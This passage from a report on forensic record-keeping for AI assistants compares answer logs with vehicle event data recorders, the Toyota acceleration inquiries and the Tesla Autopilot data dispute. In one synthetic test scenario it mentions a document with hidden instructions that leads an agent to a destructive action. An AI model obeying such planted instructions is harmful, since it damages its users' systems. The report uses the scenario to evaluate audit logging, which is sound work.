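| Transcript only | 2 KB | 2 TB | 60 TB | Confirm that the assistant gave the wrong dose |
| Transcript with configuration | 3 KB | 3 TB | 90 TB | Identify the model, settings and server, and find other answers from the same server |
| Full replay record | 85 KB | 85 TB | 2.55 PB | Examine the page, the odds and the draw, and run the model again on the same context |

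The last row leaves out complete copies of web pages and the software environment, because one copy can serve many answers. The provider can save space on contexts the same way. If 4,000 of the 10,000 tokens are a system prompt that every user shares, storing the prompt once and putting its hash in each record cuts the contexts from 40 TB a day to 24 TB. For ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages, all these figures would be two and a half times as large.

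At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 30 days of full records would cost about $51,000 a month, before backups and staff. A large provider can afford that, but privacy is a harder objection to answer. A full record contains everything in the context, including medical questions and private documents, so storing a billion of them a day creates a serious risk.

Verma says documentation adds negligible runtime, but warns that measures to make the output itself repeatable, such as fixed batches, can slow a service down.

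An alternative to the middle level that requires less logging is to record every configuration change instead of attaching the configuration to every answer. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a complaint about a bank's mortgage chatbot, in which investigators use the date of the complaint to find which prompt template, sampling settings and retrieval system were in force. This works if every server had the configuration listed in the log, but fails when requests go to the wrong servers, as some Claude requests did in August 2025, because a change log alone cannot show which users were affected. Each answer should therefore be recorded with at least a server identifier and a configuration hash.

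A company could also save full records only for risky subjects. If 5 percent of a billion daily answers concerned health, their full records would take 4.25 TB a day. But the software would have to classify the subject when it answered, and any failure in a conversation classified as harmless would leave only a limited record.

### Making the record searchable and complete

Petabytes of logs help only if investigators can find the right entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues compared plain-text logs with structured ones, in which every piece of information has a named field. Their recorder, the Agent Flight Recorder, saves eight fields for each action of an AI agent:

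- the action the model proposed
- the safety rules that checked it
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources in the context
- the versions of the code
- any other agent that had delegated the task

In September 2026 the researchers reported a test in which they planted failures in synthetic scenarios and searched for them. They measured precision, the share of search results that are correct. In one scenario, a document with hidden instructions led an agent to take a destructive action, and the researchers looked for the safety check on that action. A text search returned 79 matches, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013), while a search of the structured fields returned only the correct entry (1.0). When they checked whether another agent had delegated the action, the text search returned 13 entries, of which one was correct (0.077), and the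 structured search again had a precision of 1.0.

The size of this advantage may not carry over to real investigations. The researchers invented the failures, wrote the queries themselves and used simple text logs for comparison instead of a mature logging product. They acknowledge these limits and add that some of the gain may come from the search software. Some advantage is still plausible in the medicine case. A provider that stores the hash of each retrieved page in a separate field can list every answer that used the page about the weaker medicine. A text search for the brand name would also return questions about where to buy it.

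A plain entry took 272 bytes and a structured one took 476, or 512 with protection against tampering. If a product gave a billion answers a day and each involved ten actions, the extra 204 bytes per entry would add about 2 TB a day.

A well-organised record can also have gaps. In an evaluation published in September 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili tested NovaFabric in ten scenarios. It recorded every expected model call, and every expected tool call made through a common standard for connecting tools. But its completeness was only 0.652 when measured against all the kinds of evidence the scenarios called for, because it did not yet capture some kinds of event. The gaps affected replay. When NovaFabric replayed runs with stored model responses, only two of the ten tool-using runs finished, because it could not yet supply stored tool responses as well. According to the technical report on a later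 version, it now supplies recorded tool results, but nobody has repeated the evaluation.

NovaFabric also "fails open" by default, meaning an error in the recorder doesn't stop the agent. A consumer assistant would probably need the same rule, since few companies would let a logging fault take their product offline. But a fault that affects an answer might also affect its recording, so the record should distinguish between an empty field and one the recorder failed to fill. "No memory entries" would rule out the assistant's memory of the parent's earlier chats as a cause, but "memory entries not recorded" would not.

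### When the model runs on the user's own device

Some assistants run entirely on a personal computer or phone, so the provider may have no record. Murtuza installed LM Studio and two similar programs, Ollama and llama.cpp, on Windows and Linux. He sent ten prompts through each, shut the machines down and searched the disks.

LM Studio left the most data, including all ten prompts and answers, timestamps, the model's name and the session's settings. It can also keep text from uploaded documents after the user deletes the originals. Ollama saved the prompts that Murtuza typed into its command line but not the answers, and its history file leaves out prompts sent from other programs. With llama.cpp, prompts survived only if they were part of the command that started the program. Murtuza recovered none from the disk when using its interactive mode, but they might still be in the computer's working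 memory, which loses its contents at shutdown.

If the parent had used such a program, the investigator would have a big advantage, because the model file itself may still be on the disk. Ollama keeps hashes of a model's parts, and the file format that all three programs use includes details such as how coarsely the model's numbers were rounded to save space. Murtuza's inventory does not include token probabilities, but anyone with the model, the full prompt and the settings can recompute them without the provider's help. The investigator also usually doesn't have to consider strangers' requests processed in the same batch. But the evidence belongs to the user, who can delete it with a few clicks, perhaps just to tidy up after a bad answer.

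In other products, the assistant's software runs on the user's machine but relies on a model in the cloud. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can work this way. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, compared copies of a disk from before and after each action to see which files changed. They found the current settings, older copies of them, notes that serve as the assistant's memory, and transcripts that include tool calls and reasoning. An investigator could use these to check whether someone had recently edited the assistant's instructions, or whether an old note had confused two medicines. The cloud provider would still hold the details about the server, the batch and the model's exact version. To explain a wrong dose from such an assistant, an investigator would need the user's disk, the provider's logs, and a timestamp or request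 number to match them.

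## How vehicle event data recorders work and who may read them

Full replay records of every answer would fill petabytes, nearly all of it about answers that harmed nobody. Carmakers avoid storing so much with the event data recorder (EDR), a function in a car's electronics. It keeps data permanently only after a crash or something close to one. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), set common rules for these recorders in 2006. By model year 2021, about 99.5 percent of new light vehicles had one that met the rules, according to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024). US carmakers still install them voluntarily. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making them compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every new car already had one.

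### From the buffer to the download

While the car is running, the recorder writes speed, pedal positions and other readings into a small temporary memory. New readings replace the oldest ones, and the contents are lost if the power fails, so an uneventful drive leaves no record.

The recorder saves the buffer when a trigger occurs. The federal regulation, 49 CFR Part 563 (full text in NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders*, 2023), sets the trigger at a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds, an average acceleration of about 1.5 g. Emergency braking on a dry road, at roughly 1 g, changes a car's speed by only about 5 km/h in that time, so braking alone does not trigger the recorder. Deploying an airbag or any other single-use restraint also counts as a trigger, even if the change in speed is smaller.

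The recorder then copies the buffer into flash memory or a similar chip that keeps its contents without power. A crash can cut off the car's battery, so capacitors, which store a small electric charge, power the transfer. The recorder usually sits inside the airbag control module, and the same stored charge may also have to fire the airbags.

If an airbag fired, the recorder must lock the record so that no later event can overwrite it. When the memory is full, the manufacturer may let a new event overwrite an older one in which no airbag fired, or may leave the new event unrecorded.

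Investigators read the data with a special tool, which each manufacturer must make sure is on sale within 90 days of the vehicle's first sale. Downloading copies the data and leaves the original in the recorder.

### What the record contains and what it must survive

Part 563 requires 15 data elements, which the following table groups by subject.

| Data | When the recorder takes it | Required accuracy |
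|---|---|---|
| Change in speed during the crash | 100 times a second, for up to 0.25 seconds | ±10% |
| Largest change in speed, and when it occurred | Up to 0.3 seconds from the start of the crash | ±10% and ±3 milliseconds |
| Vehicle speed | In the seconds before the crash | ±1 km/h |
| Accelerator pedal or throttle position | In the seconds before the crash | ±5% |
| Brake on or off | In the seconds before the crash | None set |
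| Driver's seat belt and airbag warning lamp | One second before the crash | None set |
| Firing times of the driver's and passenger's front airbags | During the crash | ±2 milliseconds |
| Number of times the car had been switched on, at the crash and at the download | One second before the crash, and at download | ±1 |
| Number of events, and the time between them | During the crash | ±0.1 seconds for the time |
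| Whether the record is complete | After all the other data | None set |

Investigators can use the switch-on counts to match a record to a crash, since the regulation does not require a date. If the count was 5,210 at the recorded crash and 5,900 at the download, the car was switched on 690 times in between, and the record probably belongs to an earlier collision than the one under investigation. The completeness entry shows whether the recorder saved everything, and answer records need the same safeguard.

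The times in the table are approximate. A reading labelled "one second before" may come from any moment between 1.1 seconds before the crash and the crash itself. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in that time.

Manufacturers have to show that the data survive standard frontal and side crash tests. The record must be complete after the crash and readable for at least ten days. The rule exempts throttle, engine speed and brake data from these tests, although investigators often need to know which pedal the driver pressed. It also doesn't require tests for fire or water damage.

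### How the window grew from 5 to 20 seconds

NHTSA first proposed recording the last 8 seconds before a crash. It settled on 5 seconds in 2006, partly because it feared a longer window would overload the recorder's processor and lose data. In 2015 Congress told the agency to find out how many seconds of data investigators needed, and NHTSA commissioned the EDR Duration Study from researchers at Virginia Tech.

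The researchers first looked at recorder data from real crashes to see how often 5 seconds was too short. The recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 percent of rear-end crashes, 64 percent of intersection crashes and 88 percent of crashes in which a car left the road. The researchers counted the start as missed if the steering wheel was already turned in the earliest reading. This may overstate the problem, because the wheel is also turned when a driver is following a bend.

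Crash records could not show how much longer the window should be, because most of them ended at the 5-second limit. The researchers therefore measured how long the relevant actions lasted in two studies that had recorded people's ordinary driving over long periods. The durations differed greatly between types of crash.

| Situation | Time that covers half of cases | Time that covers 90% of cases |
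|---|---|---|
| Closing in on the vehicle ahead | 4.5 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| Approaching and crossing an intersection | 12.6 to 15.1 seconds | 16.0 to 18.6 seconds |
| Drifting out of a lane and recovering | 3.2 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

A window of 20 seconds covers 90 percent of the driver actions studied. Without intersections, 12.3 seconds would have been enough.

The recorder committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, objected that the researchers had measured how long drivers' behaviour lasts rather than how much data an investigator needs to find a cause. Some older recorders in the sample also missed steering movements of less than 16 degrees. The researchers cut 8-second recordings to 5 seconds to match the rest, and SAE argued that the discarded data could have shown whether a longer recording changes investigators' conclusions. General Motors, which already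 records 8 seconds, said 8 was more than sufficient. NHTSA replied that driver error contributes to most crashes, so investigators need to see the whole action. The evidence that 5 seconds is often too short is fairly strong, but the researchers did not test whether investigators reach better conclusions with 20 seconds than with 12.

In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule requiring event data recorders to store 20 seconds of seven kinds of pre-crash data, including speed, accelerator and brake. It also raised the sampling rate from 2 readings a second to 10. At the old rate, a driver could tap and release the brake between two readings, and the recorder would miss it. Together, the changes raise the number of readings for each kind of data from 11 to 201.

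The additional data are tiny for an AI provider. NHTSA estimated 1,330 extra bytes for each event if a car records all seven kinds. General Motors expected its records to grow from 720 to 8,260 bytes because it records 46 kinds of pre-crash data and would prefer to sample them all at the same rate. Saving the data during a crash is harder. In 2007, Ford had a system that could record more than 20 seconds, but it had no backup power and did not meet the crash-survival rules. Ford later replaced it with a recorder that met the rules and kept 5 seconds.

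### The argument over the delay

The longer window was due in all new cars with recorders from September 2027. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), a rule published in May, postponed the requirement after petitions from the industry. Each manufacturer must now include it in 25 percent of its recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028, 50 percent from September 2029, 75 percent from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Small manufacturers have until September 2032.

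Carmakers and their suppliers argued that some recorders need more memory and larger capacitors, which can require a new circuit board and housing. The suppliers' association, MEMA, said software is normally finished 18 months before production, and that delivery and testing each take another 18 months. The carmakers' association, Auto Innovators, warned that some companies might switch off their recorders if they could not redesign them in time. NHTSA estimated the delay would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million from 2027 to 2030.

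Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay. It noted that nearly 41,000 people had died on US roads in 2023, that almost all new cars already had recorders, and that the change needed little more than new software and a small amount of memory. Full compliance in 2031 would also come more than a decade after Congress's deadline for the rule. NHTSA answered that Congress had set no compliance date for carmakers. A vehicle-technology group at the engineers' organisation IEEE also objected, calling the delay a "failure of regulatory duty".

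The industry's case for more time is plausible for older designs, but NHTSA's reasoning changed. In 2024 it wrote that more than two years' notice was unnecessary and that it did not share the concern about companies switching off recorders. In 2026 it cited the risk of losing recorders as a reason for the delay. It also called the burden of the earlier date disproportionate to the benefits, although it had been unable to estimate how many deaths or injuries the better data would prevent. It estimated that upgrading a recorder would cost between $0.87 and $2.20. Cars built with the shorter window before September 2031 will stay on the road for years, and investigators cannot recover the 15 seconds of data that their recorders don't keep.

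### Who may read the data

In the United States, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 makes EDR data the property of the vehicle's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. The law firm Hirst Applegate reproduces the Act, which lets other people read the data in only five situations:

- A court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it.
- An owner or lessee consents in writing, electronically or in an audio recording.
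- Federal investigators need the data for an authorised safety investigation or inspection, and do not disclose the owner's identity.
- Emergency services need the data to respond to a crash.
- Researchers use the data to study traffic safety, and do not disclose the owner's identity or the vehicle identification number (VIN).

Data downloaded under a court order must still meet the court's usual standards for admission as evidence (U.S. Code, 2015). Hirst Applegate also notes that the Act requires the consent of "an owner", who need not be the person who owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that takes ownership of a wreck might therefore be able to consent. The year after the Act, seventeen states had their own laws limiting access, according to *That Data is Mine*, a bulletin from the law firm Amundsen Davis.

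The international rules limit what the record can reveal about a person. *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, excludes the VIN, the location, driver information, and the date and time of the event. Like the US rule, Part 563, it also excludes audio and video. In other respects it requires more than Part 563. The recorder must have room for at least three events, it must be impossible to switch off, and its data must include the status of many driver-assistance systems. But the regulation still requires only 5 seconds of pre-crash data at 2 readings a second.

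The European Union applied these standards to new types of car and van from July 2022 and to all new cars and vans from July 2024. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/545* (2022) adds that recorder data must not include or be accompanied by anything that would link them to an individual. Manufacturers must protect the data against manipulation and make wireless downloads impossible. Investigators normally use the car's diagnostic port, but must be able to connect directly to the recorder if a crash destroys the port.

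An early draft of the EU rule went further and prohibited recording the last four digits of the VIN. Peters and Bot (2024), who track EDR rules for a group of European crash investigators, argued that this would make the data useless because nobody could link them to a particular case. Several transport and safety organisations raised similar objections. Peters and Bot added that the police can identify an owner from a VIN, but a researcher cannot. The Commission dropped the ban on recording the four digits but kept the general ban on data that identify a person.

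Whether EDR data is anonymous depends on who holds it. An investigator who removes a recorder from a wreck knows which car it came from, but a researcher with thousands of anonymous records does not, and cannot match them to police reports or road conditions without further information. US carmakers must warn in the owner's manual that the police could combine EDR data with personal details from a crash investigation.

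### A separate recorder for automated driving

An EDR can show that nobody pressed the brake, but an investigator may also need to know whether a person or the car's software was supposed to be driving. A Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) records which of them was in control as timestamped entries, while an EDR stores a continuous series of measurements around a crash. If the software handed control to the driver three seconds before an impact, the DSSAD would show the handover and the EDR would show the car's speed and braking afterwards.

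The IEEE group asked NHTSA to adopt its technical standard for these recorders in the 2026 rule. NHTSA declined because Congress had asked only about the length of the EDR window and adding the standard would require a separate rulemaking. The agency is taking part in UN negotiations on automated driving that may produce DSSAD requirements. European EDRs already cover part of the gap by recording whether systems such as adaptive cruise control or automated steering were active in the last 5 seconds.

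The configuration record does a similar job for an AI assistant. In the medicine case, it would show which model recommended 6 millilitres but, like a DSSAD, would not show why.

### How an assistant's records compare

| Feature | Vehicle EDR | Consumer AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A sudden change in speed or the firing of a restraint | No reliable automatic signal of harm; often a complaint, hours or months later |
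| Window | 5 seconds before the crash, rising to 20 in the US | Everything in the assembled context, including memory entries that may be months old |
| Standard fields | 15 required in the US, with set formats and accuracy | No common format |
| Reading tool | On public sale in the US | Usually the provider's internal tools; users see only the chat |
| Ownership | The vehicle's owner or lessee in the US | Depends on contracts and privacy law; the provider or deployer usually holds the record |
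| Survival | Must survive crash tests; airbag records are locked | Faces routine deletion more than physical damage |

The most important difference is that a harmful answer has no trigger equivalent to an airbag firing. A car's sensors detect a crash within milliseconds, but an assistant's software processes "6 millilitres" in the same way as the correct dose. The harm happens later and elsewhere, and the provider may never hear of it. If the provider kept only the last 20 seconds, the record would probably be gone before the parent measured out the medicine. A trigger for AI records must therefore work with late and uncertain signs of harm.

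Cars have a smaller version of this problem, because a recorder may save nothing when a car kills a pedestrian. A 1,500-kilogram car that hits a 75-kilogram pedestrian at 50 km/h slows by only about 2.4 km/h, far below the US threshold for saving data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety suggested that automatic emergency braking should also trigger a recording, but NHTSA said this was outside the scope of its 2024 rule. The UN standard requires a recorder to save and lock the data when an external pedestrian-protection system activates, which helps only if the car has such a system and it works. A safety filter could similarly trigger the recording of an AI answer, but it would miss errors like a wrong dose.

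The recording window is easier to set for an assistant than for a vehicle, because the investigator needs the whole assembled context and nobody has to guess how many seconds to keep. A software fault that an engineer introduced days earlier falls outside that context, so the configuration and change records have to cover it.

Carmakers are furthest ahead of AI companies on independent access to evidence. After a crash, the owner has the car, and an outside expert can buy a tool to read the recorder without relying on the manufacturer's account. NHTSA used recorder data in its inquiry into unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. A person harmed by a cloud assistant usually has only the chat, while the company that may be at fault holds the rest of the evidence.

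Copying the recorder's rules without adjusting for privacy would be risky. EDR data can embarrass a driver who was speeding, but they reveal only a few seconds of driving. A conversation with an assistant can reveal an illness, a family dispute or a plan to leave a job, and stored memory can add details from months of earlier chats. A typical EDR record takes about 930 bytes, while the full replay record estimated earlier for one answer takes 85,000 bytes. Removing personal details also damages the evidence more when the record is a conversation. An investigator can study a car's speed and braking without the driver's name, but a child's age and weight are private health information and also part of the question the assistant had to answer.

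## Recorder evidence in disputed crashes

By early 2010, thousands of Toyota drivers had complained of unintended acceleration. Toyota had recalled cars because floor mats could trap the accelerator and because some pedals stuck. Critics suspected that the electronics were another cause. In these cars, sensors measure how far the driver presses the pedal, and a computer, rather than a cable, opens the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

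### What 58 Toyota recorders showed

NHTSA could not read Toyota's event data recorders until March 2010, when it received the first of ten prototype readers. By August its staff had inspected 58 vehicles. NHTSA (2011) sorted the cases into four groups.

| Finding | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| The driver pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both at once | 39 |
| The event was not unintended acceleration | 12 |
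| No recorder data from the crash | 6 |
| A floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |

In 29 of the 39 pedal cases, the recorder showed no braking. In six, the driver braked only in the last second or so, too late to slow the car much. Of the other four, two showed early braking or none, one showed braking partway through, and one showed both pedals pressed at the same time.

The floor-mat case shows that a recorder can also support the driver's account. A man in a 2007 Lexus said he had braked with both feet and could not stop. The recorder showed the brake on in every reading and the accelerator signal steady at about 2.9 volts, compared with roughly 0.8 volts when the pedal is released. It could not show what was holding the pedal down, but inspectors worked out from dirt on the carpet that someone had laid a second mat on top of the first. The recorder also showed an impossible change in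 speed, from 51 to 27 mph and back to 49 within 1.6 seconds, which NHTSA attributed to a kerb briefly holding one of the front wheels.

The recorder data alone do not establish that the 39 cases were driver error. The recorder stores a voltage from a sensor in the pedal, and a faulty sensor that falsely signaled a pressed pedal would leave the same entry. NHTSA staff therefore also examined pedals and wiring, and checked 24 of the 58 cars for stored fault codes, finding none that could explain the acceleration. Twenty-four of the 39 drivers were entering or leaving a parking space, and 31 were 55 or older, a larger share than Camry ownership would predict. It is not obvious why an electrical fault would occur more often when older drivers are parking, though these drivers might also be slower to recover from one.

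One of the 39 cases is harder to classify. A driver leaving a parking garage reported pressing the brake with both feet. The accelerator signal was exactly 3.36 volts in all six readings, and the brake was on in two of them. Holding the accelerator to the floor could produce this constant signal, but so could a stuck sensor. Inspectors ran extra tests on the circuits, found nothing wrong and counted the case as a pedal error. They were probably right, but the tests could have missed an intermittent fault.

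The 58 vehicles were not a random sample either. NHTSA had 2,203 complaints that seemed to describe unintended acceleration in Toyotas with a suitable recorder. Only 579 involved a crash, and the recorder would have saved no data without one. Staff narrowed these to 114, mostly recent, and inspected 22 of the vehicles. The remaining inspections came from police, insurers, news reports and other sources. If an electronic fault had caused one incident in a hundred, a random sample of 52 records would have included no such incident about 59 percent of the time.

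NHTSA also asked NASA to examine the electronics. In their 2011 report, NASA's engineers found no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to cause the dangerous incidents, though they described two that could in theory do so without setting a fault code. One was a software malfunction that the backup processor did not detect, and the other was a pair of pedal sensor failures that together looked like a real press. They found no evidence that either had happened on the road. But they warned that the system was too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove it free of faults, so the lack of proof did not rule out an electronic cause. Critics objected that officials had presented the result as proof that the electronics were not to blame, and that NASA had relied on Toyota's account of the design.

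### How an engineer misread a recorder

In February 2015 a 2009 Lexus accelerated over a sidewalk and into a fence while its driver was parking. She said the engine had roared before she touched the brake. Her husband, Gopal Raghavan, who has a doctorate in electrical engineering, studied the recorder data from her crash and two others in Toyotas, then petitioned NHTSA to investigate. NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2015) gives these readings from the Lexus.

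| Seconds before the trigger | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (mph) | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| Brake | Off | Off | Off | Off | Off | On |
| Accelerator signal (volts) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 2.38 | 0.78 |
| Engine speed (rpm) | 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

Raghavan pointed to the readings at 1.6 seconds, where the engine speed had doubled although the accelerator was at rest. He took this as a sign that the car had accelerated by itself.

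Part of the answer is that the recorder rounds engine speed down to a multiple of 400, so it stores 799 rpm as 400 and 800 rpm as 800. This engine idles at about 600 rpm in gear, and at 700 to 800 when the air conditioning or power steering draws extra power. If the driver turned the wheel to park and the engine went from 795 to 805 rpm, the record would show engine speed doubling.

Timing explains the rest. The recorder takes all four readings once a second, but the car updates engine speed every 24 milliseconds and the accelerator signal only every 512. The engine reading at 1.6 seconds before the trigger is therefore almost current, while the accelerator reading beside it may show where the pedal was at 2.1 seconds. If the driver started to press the accelerator at 1.9 seconds, the engine could already have been speeding up by 1.6 seconds while the record still showed the pedal at rest.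 The press would first appear in the next column, where 2.38 volts means the pedal was 71 percent of the way down.

Raghavan also noticed that all three cars were recorded coasting at 3.7 mph when they surged, and called this a "strong signature" of a common fault. But the recorder rounds speed down too, in steps of 2 km/h, so a recorded 3.7 mph (6 km/h) could be any speed from 6.0 to 7.9 km/h, and many people park at such speeds.

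The software that reads the recorder also misled Raghavan. One of his three cases was a Camry that had crashed into a hair salon in 2009 and was among NHTSA's 58. Toyota's first reading software reported the accelerator voltage as "off", "middle" or "full", and Raghavan used a printout from that version, which showed the pedal as off until the last second. NHTSA reread the same recorder with newer software and found 0.98 volts at 2.7 seconds, a slight press that the old version had reported as "off".

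NHTSA's answer is less convincing for the third car, a 2010 Corolla that hit a parked vehicle. The accelerator was at rest in the last two readings, yet the engine speed doubled between them and the car sped up from 5 to 7.5 mph. NHTSA's tests showed that a press between readings could have caused this, though the data do not show one. Its staff also drove the car for more than two thousand miles without a problem. NHTSA inferred driver error mainly because the car was less than a length from the parked vehicle and nobody was braking. The agency refused to open an investigation, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

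People can misread an AI answer record in the same ways. In the medicine case, the search tool and the model probably run on different machines with separate clocks. If the search tool's clock is half a second fast, the logs might show the wrong page arriving after the model had started to answer, and an investigator would mistakenly rule out that page as the cause. A log that rounds probabilities to two decimal places would show a token with a probability of 0.004 as 0.00, although sampling would pick it about once in 250 answers. The answer record should therefore also include the rounding rules and clock settings.

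### A fault that left no trace

In September 2007, Jean Bookout could not stop a 2005 Camry as she was leaving an Oklahoma highway. The crash badly injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Bookout said she had used the brakes and then the parking brake, and the car left long skid marks. No recorder could show which pedal she had pressed because, as NHTSA noted, the Camry did not get pre-crash recording until the 2007 model year.

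The outcome of the 2013 trial in *Bookout v. Toyota* therefore depended on what the software could have done. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that one task in the engine computer set the throttle opening. If a single bit of memory changed, that task could stop while the rest of the computer kept running, and the throttle could stay open. The same task ran many of the safety checks, so its failure might not set a fault code, and restarting the car would clear the problem. When engineers deliberately stopped the task in test cars, the driver could lose control of the throttle. Barr added that NASA had wrongly believed the computer's memory was protected against such errors.

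Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal and that nobody had shown the fault occurring in her car. In October 2013, the jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found that Toyota had acted with reckless disregard. The company settled before the jury could set punitive damages.

Barr had shown that the fault was possible, and the skid marks matched Bookout's account. The jury had no recording of the driver's pedal use to weigh against this evidence. Its verdict does not undermine NHTSA's inspections, which dealt with other crashes. Those inspections could not rule out a software fault in a car that kept no pre-crash data.

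An investigator who finds a clean error log needs to know how often the suspected fault would have left an entry in it. Suppose the investigator of the overdose initially puts the chance of a server fault at 10 percent. If such faults leave an error entry 95 percent of the time, a clean log lowers that chance to about 0.6 percent. If they leave one only 5 percent of the time, as a changed bit in a processor's memory might, the chance is still about 9.5 percent.

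### When the defendant holds the record

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. This driver-assistance system can steer and control speed but requires the driver to stay attentive. McGee had pressed the accelerator to go 62 mph, overriding Autopilot's 45 mph limit on that road. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

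The car stored more data than an ordinary event data recorder does. After a crash, its Autopilot computer packs video and sensor data into a file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company wirelessly. In this case the upload took about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025). Tesla's servers automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, by Thadani and Siddiqui, reports that two months after the crash, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician copied some data and told him it was corrupted. It adds that an Autopilot engineer later testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database.

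The family sued Tesla in 2021 and asked for the crash data in 2023. Tesla found video from the forward-facing cameras and some logs but no snapshot. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla had searched its servers for two identifiers, one for the car's computer and one for the trip. It found neither and concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

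In August 2024 the plaintiffs got the car's computers back from the Florida Highway Patrol. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held, but this could have started a software update and overwritten the deleted snapshot. The plaintiffs instead had a forensic copy made, and a hacker known online as greentheonly examined it. *Tesla verdict rocked by hacker-recovered data in fatal autopilot crash case* (Tollefson, 2025) quotes Todd Poses, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who confirmed hiring the hacker. A file marked for deletion usually stays in place until new data replace it, and the hacker found the snapshot within minutes. He also found the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

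Tesla then acknowledged that the data had been on its servers all along. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," its lawyer told the jury. The plaintiffs accused the company of hiding evidence, and Electrek described years of "deception and misdirection". In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but saw too little evidence that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy data. She ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data.

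Whether or not Tesla acted honestly, the plaintiffs could prove it wrong only because the police had kept the car's computers for five years. If an assistant's provider searched for the parent's answer under the wrong identifier and reported no record, there would be no second copy to disprove the report.

Both sides had the data but disagreed about what it meant. The hacker's video shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, which at 62 mph is 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. Tesla said this proved that an attentive driver could have reacted, and McGee admitted that he would have had a clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds. The plaintiffs stressed that the car had detected the obstacles but neither sounded an alert nor braked. According to the court's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the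 parties also disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

Some of the plaintiffs' evidence came from long before the crash. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" from Autopilot for inattentive driving, and he often cleared them by pulling over, shifting into park and setting off again. A recorder that kept only the last few seconds would not have captured this history. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports one of the main arguments it supported, that the system did too little to keep drivers attentive. The plaintiffs also argued that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to the kinds of road it was designed for.

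In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible, and the company had to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. In its motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) argued that the dispute over the data had nothing to do with whether the car was defective and had inflamed the jury. The judge had ruled that the dispute was irrelevant to punitive damages but had let the plaintiffs use it in closing as a sign that Tesla knew its product was at fault. One of the plaintiffs' experts told the press that the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a "cover up". Her remark supports Tesla's complaint about the size of the award, though she was not on the jury.

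Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla in July. The appeal was still pending in late 2026.

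## How long providers keep conversations and what the law makes them keep

Unlike the Tesla plaintiffs, a person harmed by a cloud assistant depends mostly on records held by the provider or the deployer. Either may delete those records on a fixed schedule, often within 30 days.

### Ordinary, deleted and temporary chats

OpenAI keeps an ordinary ChatGPT conversation until the user deletes it, then erases its own copy within 30 days, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. It makes exceptions for security, for legal duties (such as a 2025 court order to preserve chats) and for chats it has already separated from the user's account. Files can outlast the conversation. If the parent in the medicine case had uploaded a photo of the bottle and the app had saved it to the file library, deleting the chat would not delete the photo.

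Claude users also control how long their chats are kept, and Anthropic erases deleted chats within 30 days. If a user allows training on their chats, the company may keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Meta's general privacy policy sets no fixed period, and the company decides case by case.

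Character.AI, whose companion chatbots play invented characters, seems to keep chats longest. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in January 2026 the company began archiving conversations that had been inactive for six months, and that users can restore them at any time. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, a machine-written summary, found no maximum retention period in the company's privacy policy. An automated assessment by Terms.Law adds that a character shared with other users may stay online after its creator deletes their account. The character's description could help an investigator because it is part of the assembled context, though the creator may have edited it since the harmful answer.

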